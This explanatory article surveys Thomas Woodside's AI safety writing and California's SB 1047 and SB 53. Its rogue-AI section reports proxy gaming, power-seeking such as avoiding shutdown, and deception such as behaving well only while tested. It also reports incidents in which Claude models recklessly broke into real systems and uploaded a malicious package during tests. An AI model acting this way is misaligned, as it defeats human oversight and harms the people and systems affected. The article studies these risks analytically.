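# Thomas Woodside on Catastrophic AI Risks and State AI Safety Law

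## Who is Thomas Woodside, and what did he argue about AI safety research?

Thomas Woodside is a machine learning researcher who became an advocate for laws on the safety of advanced AI. He worked on California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and SB 53, a 2025 state law on the most capable AI models. Before that he wrote about AI safety research, mostly with the researcher Dan Hendrycks. People in that field try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and many of them, including Hendrycks and Woodside, worry most about existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential.

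### Career

Woodside earned a computer science degree at Yale and worked as a machine learning engineer at start-ups and NASA, according to his biography at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He then researched machine learning safety and security at UC Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs. There he also helped write two newsletters, one for machine learning researchers and one for general readers.

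Woodside went to CSET on a Horizon Junior Fellowship. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes his job there as bridging technical and policy discussions of AI. He helped make research grants and wrote explainers on language models. In February 2024, he urged Congress to put a recent White House order into statute. The order required developers of the most advanced models to report safety test results to the federal government.

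He then went to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours describes as the Center's advocacy affiliate. The guest notes to Precision-Guided Podcast's *Legislating Artificial Intelligence* list him as a policy analyst there and the Fund as a co-sponsor of SB 1047. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and works with its author.

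He later co-founded the Secure AI Project with Nick Beckstead, who leads it. Beckstead trained as a philosopher and had been an early employee of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chief executive of the Future Fund and policy lead at the Center for AI Safety. Woodside is the Project's senior policy advisor and, according to the notes to The Intelligence Horizon's *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy*, a lead advocate for SB 53.

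### Pragmatic AI Safety

In 2022, while Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, he and Woodside published *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of posts on forums used by AI safety researchers. They began by arguing that safety research had not kept pace with deep learning. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needed two graphics processors to train, while the best models of 2022 needed thousands. Much of safety research was still mathematics about hypothetical future systems. Newer work on real neural networks was more concrete, but it often made the networks more capable.

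Hendrycks and Woodside argued for a third approach alongside these two. They said safety researchers should adopt the habits that had made machine learning productive, such as working on small, measurable problems and competing on shared tests. Researchers should also avoid advancing AI's abilities in the name of safety, and should study the organisations, incentives and culture around an AI system as well as the system itself.

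Most of the argument in the sequence concerns the second of those demands. By "capabilities externality", they mean a side effect of safety research that makes AI systems more capable in general. They count prediction, reasoning, planning, efficiency, carrying out clear instructions and even helpfulness as general capabilities. Their definition excludes a model that only forecasts the climate.

Hendrycks and Woodside begin by observing that a model that understands the world better can foresee more of the harm its actions might do, but can also do more harm. They still think safety can be separated from capability. People can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind, and Hendrycks and Woodside think intelligence and good conduct are distinct in machines too. So safety researchers have something to work on besides making models smarter.

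If one AI system attacks and another defends, both will become more capable over time, so the outcome depends on the gap between them and how fast it is changing. Hendrycks and Woodside apply the same reasoning to safety in general, arguing that researchers should improve safety's scaling laws (the regular ways in which performance rises with computing power and data) relative to those of capability. A safety gain that comes with an equal capability gain leaves the ratio of safety to capability about the same and brings dangerous systems nearer. These side effects are probably tolerable when only a handful of people work on safety, but Hendrycks and Woodside wanted thousands of ordinary machine learning researchers to take it up, and at that scale the side effects could outweigh the benefit.

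Hendrycks and Woodside say researchers should determine which kind of work they are doing by measuring both safety and capabilities, never by intuition. Their example comes from image recognition, where ImageNet is a standard test of how accurately a model classifies pictures. Anomaly detection is the safety skill of noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Researchers score it by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen anomaly as stranger than a randomly chosen normal input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Hendrycks and Woodside plotted many methods on the two scores and found a trend line showing that better classifiers tend to be better detectors.

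A small equation captures the use they make of this. Let *f*(*C*) be the detection score that the trend line gives for accuracy *C*. If a new method moves a model from accuracy *C*₁ to *C*₂, and from detection score *S*₁ to *S*₂, then

*S*₂ − *S*₁ = [*f*(*C*₂) − *f*(*C*₁)] + remainder

A better classifier would have produced the part in brackets, so only the remainder is progress on safety in particular. A paper that reports a large rise in detection but has a remainder of zero is capabilities research, whatever its author intended. The remainder also matters for a reason unrelated to slowing AI down. If the line on the graph is extended to perfect accuracy, detection reaches only about 88%, so any further gain has to come from improving detection at a given level of accuracy.

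Some popular research fails the test. Preference learning, which trains a model on people's judgements about which of its outputs is better, fails because people prefer smarter outputs, so the training rewards smartness. Hendrycks and Woodside instead recommended teaching models about wellbeing, promises, impartiality and other things that matter in ethical theories, because such material contains much less information about how to perform tasks in general. Truthfulness fails in part. They split it into accuracy, calibration (stating beliefs with the right confidence) and honesty (reporting the beliefs one has), and kept the last two.

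An obvious objection is that much of what makes AI safer also makes it more useful. Robustness and training on human feedback are the usual examples. If safety researchers refuse all such work, they give up some of their most realistic approaches for what may be a small delay in the adoption of AI.

Hendrycks and Woodside concede part of this. If safety research ever becomes impossible without new capabilities, they say, there will be more reason to accept the externalities, but they deny that the field had reached that point. Almost no paper on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) had raised ordinary accuracy, and work on detecting unfamiliar inputs usually leaves the finished model unchanged. They thought it neither cautious nor necessary to spend years on general capabilities before studying safety. They also admit that companies are more likely to deploy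 a system that looks safe, so even safety research that doesn't improve capabilities could speed up AI a little. They call this effect very small and point out that a person who worried about it consistently could not discuss AI risk at all.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks safety research *always* needs capability. It is a weaker answer to the cost-benefit version of the objection, because the two never estimate how much a given externality speeds AI up. Without some such figure, it's hard to say whether avoiding preference learning was worthwhile. Adversarial robustness, their favourite example of research without externalities, is also a slightly awkward choice. By their own account, progress on it had been slow, and no model had reached human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple set of handwritten digits, so some areas may be free of externalities partly because little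 in them works yet.

### Choosing research in a complex system

The sociotechnical part of the programme is based on complex systems theory. A complex system has many interacting parts, and nobody can predict its behaviour by studying each part alone. Power grids, financial markets and brains are standard examples. Hendrycks and Woodside also count neural networks, the companies that run them, and the AI research community as complex systems.

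They draw advice from this about which research to do. Safety researchers often ask what short chain of events would lead from a proposal's success to safe advanced AI. This well-meant question, they say, filters out causes that work indirectly. Engineers who analyse hazards used to trace each accident back along a chain to a root cause, but in many industries they now look for the many conditions that contributed. Nancy Leveson, who has advised on high-risk technologies across several industries, considers the most important of these to be safety culture, the shared habits and incentives that lead an organisation's staff to notice, report and fix dangers.

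So a research problem can be worth funding because of how it shapes the people who work on it. Building highly reliable systems, for example, trains researchers to think about rare disasters, while improving average accuracy does not. In 2022, the two wrote that many machine learning researchers rolled their eyes at talk of safety. To change this, they proposed offering researchers interesting, well-defined problems with funding. They expected warnings to do little, especially warnings from people who had contributed nothing to the field.

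For the same reason, they favoured pursuing a range of research directions. Nobody knew what the first very advanced systems would look like, and problems tend to get harder to solve the longer people neglect them. They gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The safety community had put a very large share of its effort there, and few of its members were working on the rest of deep learning when it took off. They argued that a whole field should not back only the most promising idea, even if a single researcher reasonably can.

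They compared this to an investor's portfolio, but a commenter objected to the comparison. Investors diversify because they will give up some expected return for less variance. People trying to prevent extinction should care only about reducing its probability as much as they can, so they should consider what each researcher is good at and how quickly returns diminish as more people work on a topic. That objection to the analogy seems right. The commenter still thought a varied portfolio was probably worthwhile, because the field learns from trying things.

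The wider argument has a weakness, which Hendrycks and Woodside partly acknowledge. Evidence about safety culture comes from industries that learn from their accidents, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it. They therefore rely on factors that have helped in many other high-risk settings. They also warn that research only loosely connected to its purpose can drift away from it, especially when the people doing it never shared that purpose. At least one senior researcher adopted their general outlook. In *Complex Systems are Hard to Control*, the head of Hendrycks's doctoral lab credited Hendrycks as an early proponent and argued that straightforward attempts to control complex systems have unintended consequences.

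Hendrycks and Woodside also criticized reasoning "in the limit", where a researcher imagines an unboundedly intelligent machine and asks for proof that it is safe. They thought this could be a useful exercise but a poor foundation for every research agenda, because nobody knows what kind of system to write the proof about and feedback is very sparse. Security engineers try to make attacks not worth attempting, and they layer imperfect protections instead of looking for a perfect defence. By that standard, going from 99.9% safe to 99.99% is highly valuable.

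In another post, *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, the pair say that machine learning advances when someone turns a vague goal into a number and many people then compete to improve it. Defining the problem is thus a large part of the work. At least one reader took the post to mean that technical researchers could make AI safe without really changing what they did. The reply was that the post explained how the field makes progress and recommended no safety technique.

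In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, the practical companion, Hendrycks and Woodside rate research areas from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They also analyze each area's capabilities externalities and list criticisms of it. Adversarial robustness gets three for importance but one for neglectedness. Automated moral philosophy gets three for both and one for tractability, and they list "Nothing" under "what researchers are doing now." Another area is power-averseness, which means building models that avoid gaining more power than a task needs. This avoids the externality problem because it would restrict what a model can do, but they question whether any military would want it.

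Woodside also helped create MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games that compares the reward an AI agent earns with its harmful conduct along the way. The benchmark fits the programme closely because it turns a vague worry about power-seeking and unethical behaviour into a number that other researchers can try to improve.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Woodside wrote *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* on his own in July 2022. Safety researchers often talked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as something that would "kick in" one day. Woodside argued that it had already begun. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo had improved by playing against themselves. Google was using AI to help design AI chips. Programmers, presumably including some who built AI, were using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. All of this still needed people, and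 Woodside thought their slowness was preventing a sudden runaway. He expected people to become less and less involved.

Commenters argued about what such examples prove. One camp expected AI to take over AI research gradually, while the other expected an abrupt leap. One commenter reasoned that small gains without a leap must favour the gradualists, at least slightly, because those observations were more likely under their theory. Someone closer to the other camp replied that believers in a leap had also expected small gains first, so the evidence barely distinguished the two theories. The second commenter's argument is stronger for 2022, because evidence favours a theory only to the extent that it was less likely under the rival theory.

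Woodside said he had made the list mainly for forecasting, because the work was scattered across fields and nobody was tracking it. He also applied his worry about externalities to his own post, saying he wouldn't want anyone to show it to good researchers outside capabilities work as a sign that very advanced AI was near.

Woodside kept collecting examples of AI improving AI, first in *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress* that December and then on a Center for AI Safety page, *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023), which had 39 entries by October 2023. Nearly all the newest entries were about language models working on language models by writing their prompts, generating their training data, or debugging their code.

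By 2026 there were too many examples to list. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* that AI was writing 80% of the production code at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, according to the company's essay *When AI builds itself*. Favaro and Clark, who wrote the essay, said that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. They also reported that Claude models could finish increasingly long software tasks, measured by how long a person would need, rising from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that. In September, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now building its own successor* that two leading labs had disclosed in the same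 week that AI was increasingly building its next version.

So Woodside was right early on about the direction of change. The dispute in his comment section is still unresolved. In June, Anthropic held that AI could not yet design and develop its successor without human help, and that this ability was not inevitable. In August, Booth (2026) found in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* that companies were racing to automate AI research while people argued about whether progress was about to accelerate. Lines of code are also a loose measure of research, since an engineer can ship eight times as much code without the models improving eight times as fast.

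### Emergent abilities

At CSET, Woodside examined whether language models acquire new abilities suddenly, a question that had reached Congress in garbled form. His April 2024 CSET explainer, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, begins by distinguishing two meanings of "emergence". In the study of complex systems, the word describes a whole that is hard to understand from its parts. Every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, because programmers design only the network's simple structure and its training procedure. Language model researchers had begun to use the word more narrowly, for abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models get larger.

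The narrower sense became popular through a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google. In one much-cited case, models were bad at three-digit addition until they reached a certain size, and then their performance jumped. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford answered that such jumps were a "mirage" produced by the choice of score. The usual score gave no partial credit. When Schaeffer's team measured how far an answer was from the correct one, digit by digit, performance improved smoothly.

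For example, suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³, which is about 13% at *p* = 0.5, 73% at 0.9, and 97% at 0.99. If only fully correct answers count, a steady increase in *p* looks like a sudden jump.

Woodside thought the House Science Committee went too far when it wrote that the Stanford paper had "debunked" the earlier one. Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scores might hide gradual improvement. Those scores are also often the ones that matter in practice, since a model that can *almost* do a task is hardly more useful than one that can't do it at all. And the Stanford group had devised their smooth scores after others had found the jumps. Woodside thought the significant open question was whether anyone could devise such scores beforehand.

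Woodside doubted that it would be easy to find a measure that rises smoothly with a model's size and predicts when dangerous abilities will appear. For example, the RAND Corporation had recently had teams spend hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model and some without, to test whether the model helped. It didn't seem to, and it is hard to see what easily measured quantity would show in advance which model would be the first to help. Testing a finished model also leaves gaps. Asking a model to "think step by step" can greatly improve its mathematics with no further training, so a test that omits this instruction will understate what the model can do. A test can also show that an ability is present but generally cannot show that it is absent.

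Researchers were still having this debate in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as among the most interesting phenomena in the scaling of models, then presents the Stanford criticism. There is some new support for real jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in miniature models and likens them to those in large ones. A phase transition is an abrupt change of state, as when water freezes. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports results that also fit this interpretation, but it covers too narrow a range of models to settle the question. These findings bear on whether emergence is real, but they help less with Woodside's practical problem of predicting before training which dangerous abilities a larger model will have, including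 the ones nobody has thought to measure.

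## How does he think AI could cause a catastrophe?

Woodside's fullest answer is *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which he and two colleagues from the Center for AI Safety wrote for the general public rather than machine learning researchers. Hendrycks was the first author, and one of the main arguments comes from a paper he wrote alone, so the overview isn't a record of Woodside's personal opinions.

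Woodside and his two co-authors trace the danger to four causes. The first is malicious use, where people might use AI to do harm intentionally. The second is the AI race, where competition might drive companies and countries to take risks that none of them wants. The third is organisational risks, where accidents might happen within organisations. The fourth is rogue AIs, which might pursue goals their makers never intended and can't correct.

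*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes several malicious uses of AI, including terrorists getting help with biological weapons, people deliberately releasing harmful AI agents, mass propaganda, and governments or companies making their power permanent. The danger grows with the number of people who have access, because only one of them needs to be malicious or reckless. But giving access only to a trusted few makes a permanent concentration of power more likely, so the paper recommends balancing the two risks.

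### The race

Hendrycks and colleagues think that failing to stop AI races "would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe". They argue that people who all prefer caution can still end up rushing.

In their example, military leaders believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Suppose the leaders think extinction is *k* times as bad as defeat, and expect to win if they automate and keep control. They will then automate whenever *k* is below about 10 (0.10*k* < 0.99). People at war often see defeat as the end of everything they care about, so a *k* near 1 is plausible. But the enemy's leaders can make the same calculation, and if both sides automate, neither gains much of an advantage and both risk losing control.

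Companies are under similar pressure. Ford developed the Pinto in only 25 months while imported cars were taking its customers, and put the fuel tank where a rear collision could make it explode. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. An AI developer that tests its models for longer will release them later than a less careful rival.

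People can hand control to machines through steps that each look sensible, without any AI seizing power. AI speeds up fighting until commanders can't follow it, so they let AI make more of the decisions. In 2010, automated trading programs amplified an ordinary market fluctuation and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. The market soon recovered, but a "flash war" between automated militaries could do permanent harm. In the economy, companies that automate outcompete those that don't, and people gradually lose the skills they would need to take back control.

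Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the claim that racing is in each side's interest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They describe the usual view, which treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back than if both raced.

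Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong because racing endangers the winner too, and winning may not bring lasting dominance. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but say that countries can influence one another's choices. If they are right, the main obstacle to an agreement is mistrust, which is easier to deal with than a constant incentive to cheat. But leaders act on the payoffs they *believe* they face, and the example of the 10% risk assumes only that leaders believe defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction.

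Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger claim about companies, that their employees' concern for safety cannot withstand competition. They cite OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which began as a non-profit and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-minded staff then left to found Anthropic, which came to believe that it too had to sell products.

In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) until its filters against misuse improved.

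So the claim that safety doesn't stand a chance is too strong. But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the training delay, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The race argument is about whether Anthropic would hold back if that meant falling behind its rivals, and a delay with so small an effect can't show that.

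### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the race as a form of evolution, drawing heavily on Hendrycks's own *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). They start from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some variants spread more than others. AI seems to meet all three. Developers build many different systems and base new models on successful older ones, and some models are used far more than others.

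These conditions don't determine which traits will spread, so the argument also needs the premises that selection favours selfish traits and that it overpowers people's attempts to choose safer ones. The three support the first premise by comparing an AI that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. The second AI has more options, so it may get better results. They support the other premise by arguing that if selfish AIs perform better, some competitor will choose them even when most companies refuse. Competition also has to continue, and Hendrycks concedes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that unprecedented global coordination could thwart the process.

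They use "selfish" for any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI is selfish in this sense if it puts people out of work, or if it is so charming that its users won't let anyone switch it off.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to copy, improve or abandon. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

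Competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous, either. Flying became much safer while airlines and manufacturers competed, because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. Nuclear power became safer too. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and its inner workings are hard to understand. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become a grave danger if they ever "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

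This is a strong reply to the idea that market competition by itself produces power-hungry machines. It is a weaker reply to the idea that people will gradually come to depend on AI, partly because the two sides use "selfish" differently. Boudry and Friederich would call an AI that people keep because they love it domesticated, while Hendrycks and his co-authors would call it selfish. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also sides with the critics, on the grounds that developers select AI for usefulness, which inclines it to flatter people rather than dominate them. But flattery can easily make people reluctant to give an AI up. As for aviation, regulation helped make it safe, and Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI regulated too.

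Boudry restated his case in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), arguing against three scientists, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who had warned about AI that can evolve. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, and their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, which makes feral AI a less remote possibility, though such copying isn't yet evolution.

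*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives another reason to distrust the comparison with dogs. Breeders of animals and plants have selected for traits that don't affect people's ability to control reproduction, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a cleverer system may be harder to control. This seems to me the best objection to the domestication argument, because it applies even while people do all the selecting.

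*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) provides a little experimental evidence. In the experiment, populations of 20 AI agents worked on arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. The agents all ran on the same Claude model and differed only in their standing instructions. In one market, agents lost money for wrong answers. In another, they lost nothing for wrong answers but paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Agents with altered copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt.

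Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when errors were costly and fell from 37% to 10% when words were costly. Nobody had set out to reward wrong answers, but agents that saved money by writing less also skipped the working they needed to get the sums right. By the end, some instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In a comparison group with no selection, accuracy rose to 67%, which wasn't a statistically significant change, so random changes to the instructions don't explain the drop.

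The agents never learned the payment rules or got any feedback, so they couldn't have been scheming. The experiment supports the claim that selection can produce harmful behaviour that no person or AI intends. It doesn't test the claim about selfishness, because bad arithmetic isn't an attempt to gain power. It also doesn't refute Boudry and Friederich, since Pilgrim and colleagues controlled reproduction throughout. In addition, a real customer who checked the answers would soon have changed the payment rule. The result is more worrying for qualities that customers can't easily check.

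It is uncertain how long people will keep selecting AI systems. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people will at least initially decide which systems get computing power, even as AI does more of the work of designing its successors. People also cannot rely on mutual benefit to keep AI helpful. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that an arrangement can be good for both sides without natural selection favouring it.

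### Accidents and safety culture

Hendrycks and colleagues use three cases to show that organisations have accidents even when they aren't racing competitors and nobody intends harm. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, when the space race had largely died down and NASA had some of the world's best engineers. The Chernobyl reactor exploded later that year after a poorly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test at a state-run plant. At Three Mile Island, in 1979, a maintenance tag covered some indicator lights, so the operators didn't notice that a critical valve was closed.

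The sociologist Charles Perrow calls such accidents "normal" in complex systems, whose parts interact in unforeseen ways. The three expect AI to be more prone to them, since engineers understand reactors much better than they understand neural networks. They describe how OpenAI researchers accidentally flipped the sign of a training reward while cleaning up code. The model, which was meant to be helpful, was trained overnight to write hateful and sexually explicit text.

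Challenger is a slightly awkward example of disaster without competition. Hendrycks and his co-authors blame a culture of keeping up the pace of launches, so NASA was in a hurry even if it had no serious rival. A few notorious disasters also can't show how common disasters are. Boudry and Friederich note that nuclear power causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents. That record suggests organisations can run dangerous technology safely, and Hendrycks and his co-authors agree. They say accidents will happen, so the aim should be to stop them from growing into catastrophes.

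They think safety culture does much to prevent accidents. In organisations that have it, leaders treat safety as a goal, staff can report problems without fear of punishment, and people study near misses as well as accidents. Some aircraft carriers and air traffic control systems have operated this way for years. Rules alone aren't enough. For example, according to a former launch officer, the US Air Force once set the unlock codes for its nuclear missiles to eight zeros.

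Auditors would check whether a company's precautions work and report directly to its board, so that managers couldn't hide the results. Information security would keep outsiders from stealing a model, which matters more for AI than for most machinery because a thief can copy it endlessly. The three also want layered defences. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and their misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But one in ten still gets through if they all miss the same attacks, so the layers need to fail in different ways.

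In one of the overview's invented stories, a company's chief risk officer warns that its precautions are too weak, loses the argument, and eventually resigns. A non-disparagement agreement keeps the officer quiet, so the public never hears of the danger.

Two people who left AI companies in the autumn of 2026 publicly criticized them. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026) that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

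These resignations support the claim that safety culture at leading AI companies is weak, and Robinson's former job makes his account somewhat more credible. But two departures are weak evidence about organisations that large, since employees who stay because they are satisfied with a company's safety work rarely make the news. The resignations also don't show whether a better culture would prevent an AI catastrophe.

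### Losing control of AI systems

The discussion of rogue AIs is the most technical part of the account, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it is more speculative than the rest. They describe four mechanisms by which AIs could go rogue.

Proxy gaming happens when an AI does well on a measurable stand-in for what people want but fails at the actual goal. OpenAI once rewarded a game-playing system for its score in a boat race. The system found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it never finished the course. A more capable system would be better at finding such loopholes and could do more damage with them.

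Goal drift is a change in an AI's goals over time. People often want money at first for what it buys and later for its own sake. An AI that learns from rewards might similarly come to value something that was once only a means to an end. Groups of AIs that imitate and compete with one another might also change goals as a group. The three call this their most speculative topic.

AI systems could seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Even a robot that only fetches coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee afterwards. The three expect such behaviour to emerge sometimes unless developers counteract it, and cite MACHIAVELLI, the benchmark Woodside helped create. Ambitious goals and little supervision make power-seeking more likely.

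Deception would hide all of this from the people in charge. Volkswagen programmed its cars to emit less pollution during official tests than on the road. An AI that knew when people were testing it might also behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. In an early, simple case of deception, a robot arm learned to appear to hold a ball by placing its hand between the ball and the camera.

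Some of Anthropic's own tests went wrong in 2026 in ways relevant to these claims. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

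The misconfiguration is good evidence for the organisational argument, because a small mistake in a setup meant to make AI safer let models reach real systems. The models' recklessness also supports the more general worry that a model will pursue its task at the expense of what people want, which is close to proxy gaming. But the models were working on tasks that people had given them, so the incidents don't show a drive for power. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so they don't support the claim about deception, and they don't test goal drift.

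### How the risks combine, and what to do about them

The four sources can make one another worse. A company in a race might spend less on information security, and a model stolen as a result could reach terrorists. Researchers in a hurry might mistake gains in capability for progress on safety and so speed up the race, which is again the problem of capabilities externalities. An arms race would also make any later loss of control deadlier. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want broad social measures as well as technical research aimed directly at preventing extinction. They cite earlier work on broad interventions by Beckstead, who later became Woodside's co-founder.

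Their main proposals are as follows.

| Source of risk | Kind of cause | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Limit access to dangerous biological capabilities; check who customers are; require evidence of minimal catastrophic risk before open release; hold developers of general-purpose AI liable for harm |
| AI race | Structural | Regulate safety; document training data; keep people in charge of major decisions, including nuclear launches; use AI for cyberdefence; make international agreements that countries can verify; eventually put general-purpose AI under public control |
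| Organisational risks | Accidental | Hire outsiders to look for dangers; show that a model is safe before training it; release models in stages; plan for incidents; appoint a chief risk officer and internal auditors; assign at least 30% of research scientists to safety |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | Keep AI out of high-risk uses until there is proof of safety; build a shared international off-switch; make cloud providers liable for rogue AIs on their machines; fund research on honesty, transparency and hidden behaviour |

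Several of the organisational proposals resemble duties in the state laws that Woodside later promoted, but others go much further. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. They reason that developers have the most control over their models and will be more careful if they have to pay for the harm. They would also accept another system that covers harms the company could have prevented. Liability would probably work best for medium-sized disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has and nobody could sue after human extinction.

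Public control is the most drastic of the proposals. The three suggest that countries might develop advanced AI together, as they study particle physics together at CERN. This would remove some of the incentive to race, but it would also concentrate power over AI, which they warn about under malicious use. They want democratic accountability and strong checks and balances, but say little about how to maintain them in a project with no competitors.

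How much of this is worthwhile depends on how large the danger is. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI development should go slowly enough to make existential risk negligible, and give under 0.001% per century as an example. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, according to *AISN #81*, though he considered current models low-risk. This was a personal estimate, and nobody knows how to measure such a probability well. But it is more than ten thousand times the 0.001% example, and it covers a decade rather than a century. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be far from negligible by that standard.

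## What did SB 1047 and SB 53 require, and why did only one become law?

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wanted the law to hold AI developers responsible for harm their models cause. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced two California bills with a similar aim. The first, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The second, SB 53, mainly requires developers to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risks. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

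### SB 1047

SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. It also covered versions of those models that another company had spent at least $10 million modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The developer had to do business in California but didn't have to be based there.

Before training a model, SB 1047 required a developer to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and put reasonable safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer couldn't release it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 version,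 lists what counted as critical harm: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that an AI committed on its own. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

Outside auditors would check that developers complied, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would set the auditing standards. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

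The attorney general could sue a developer if a model it directly controlled caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

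The liability in SB 1047 was not entirely new, because the common law has no general exemption for harm that a computer causes. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, told 80,000 Hours that some companies assume nobody can sue them over software because a few statutes do give such protection. The bill mainly added a power for the state to go to court over an imminent threat, before anyone was hurt.

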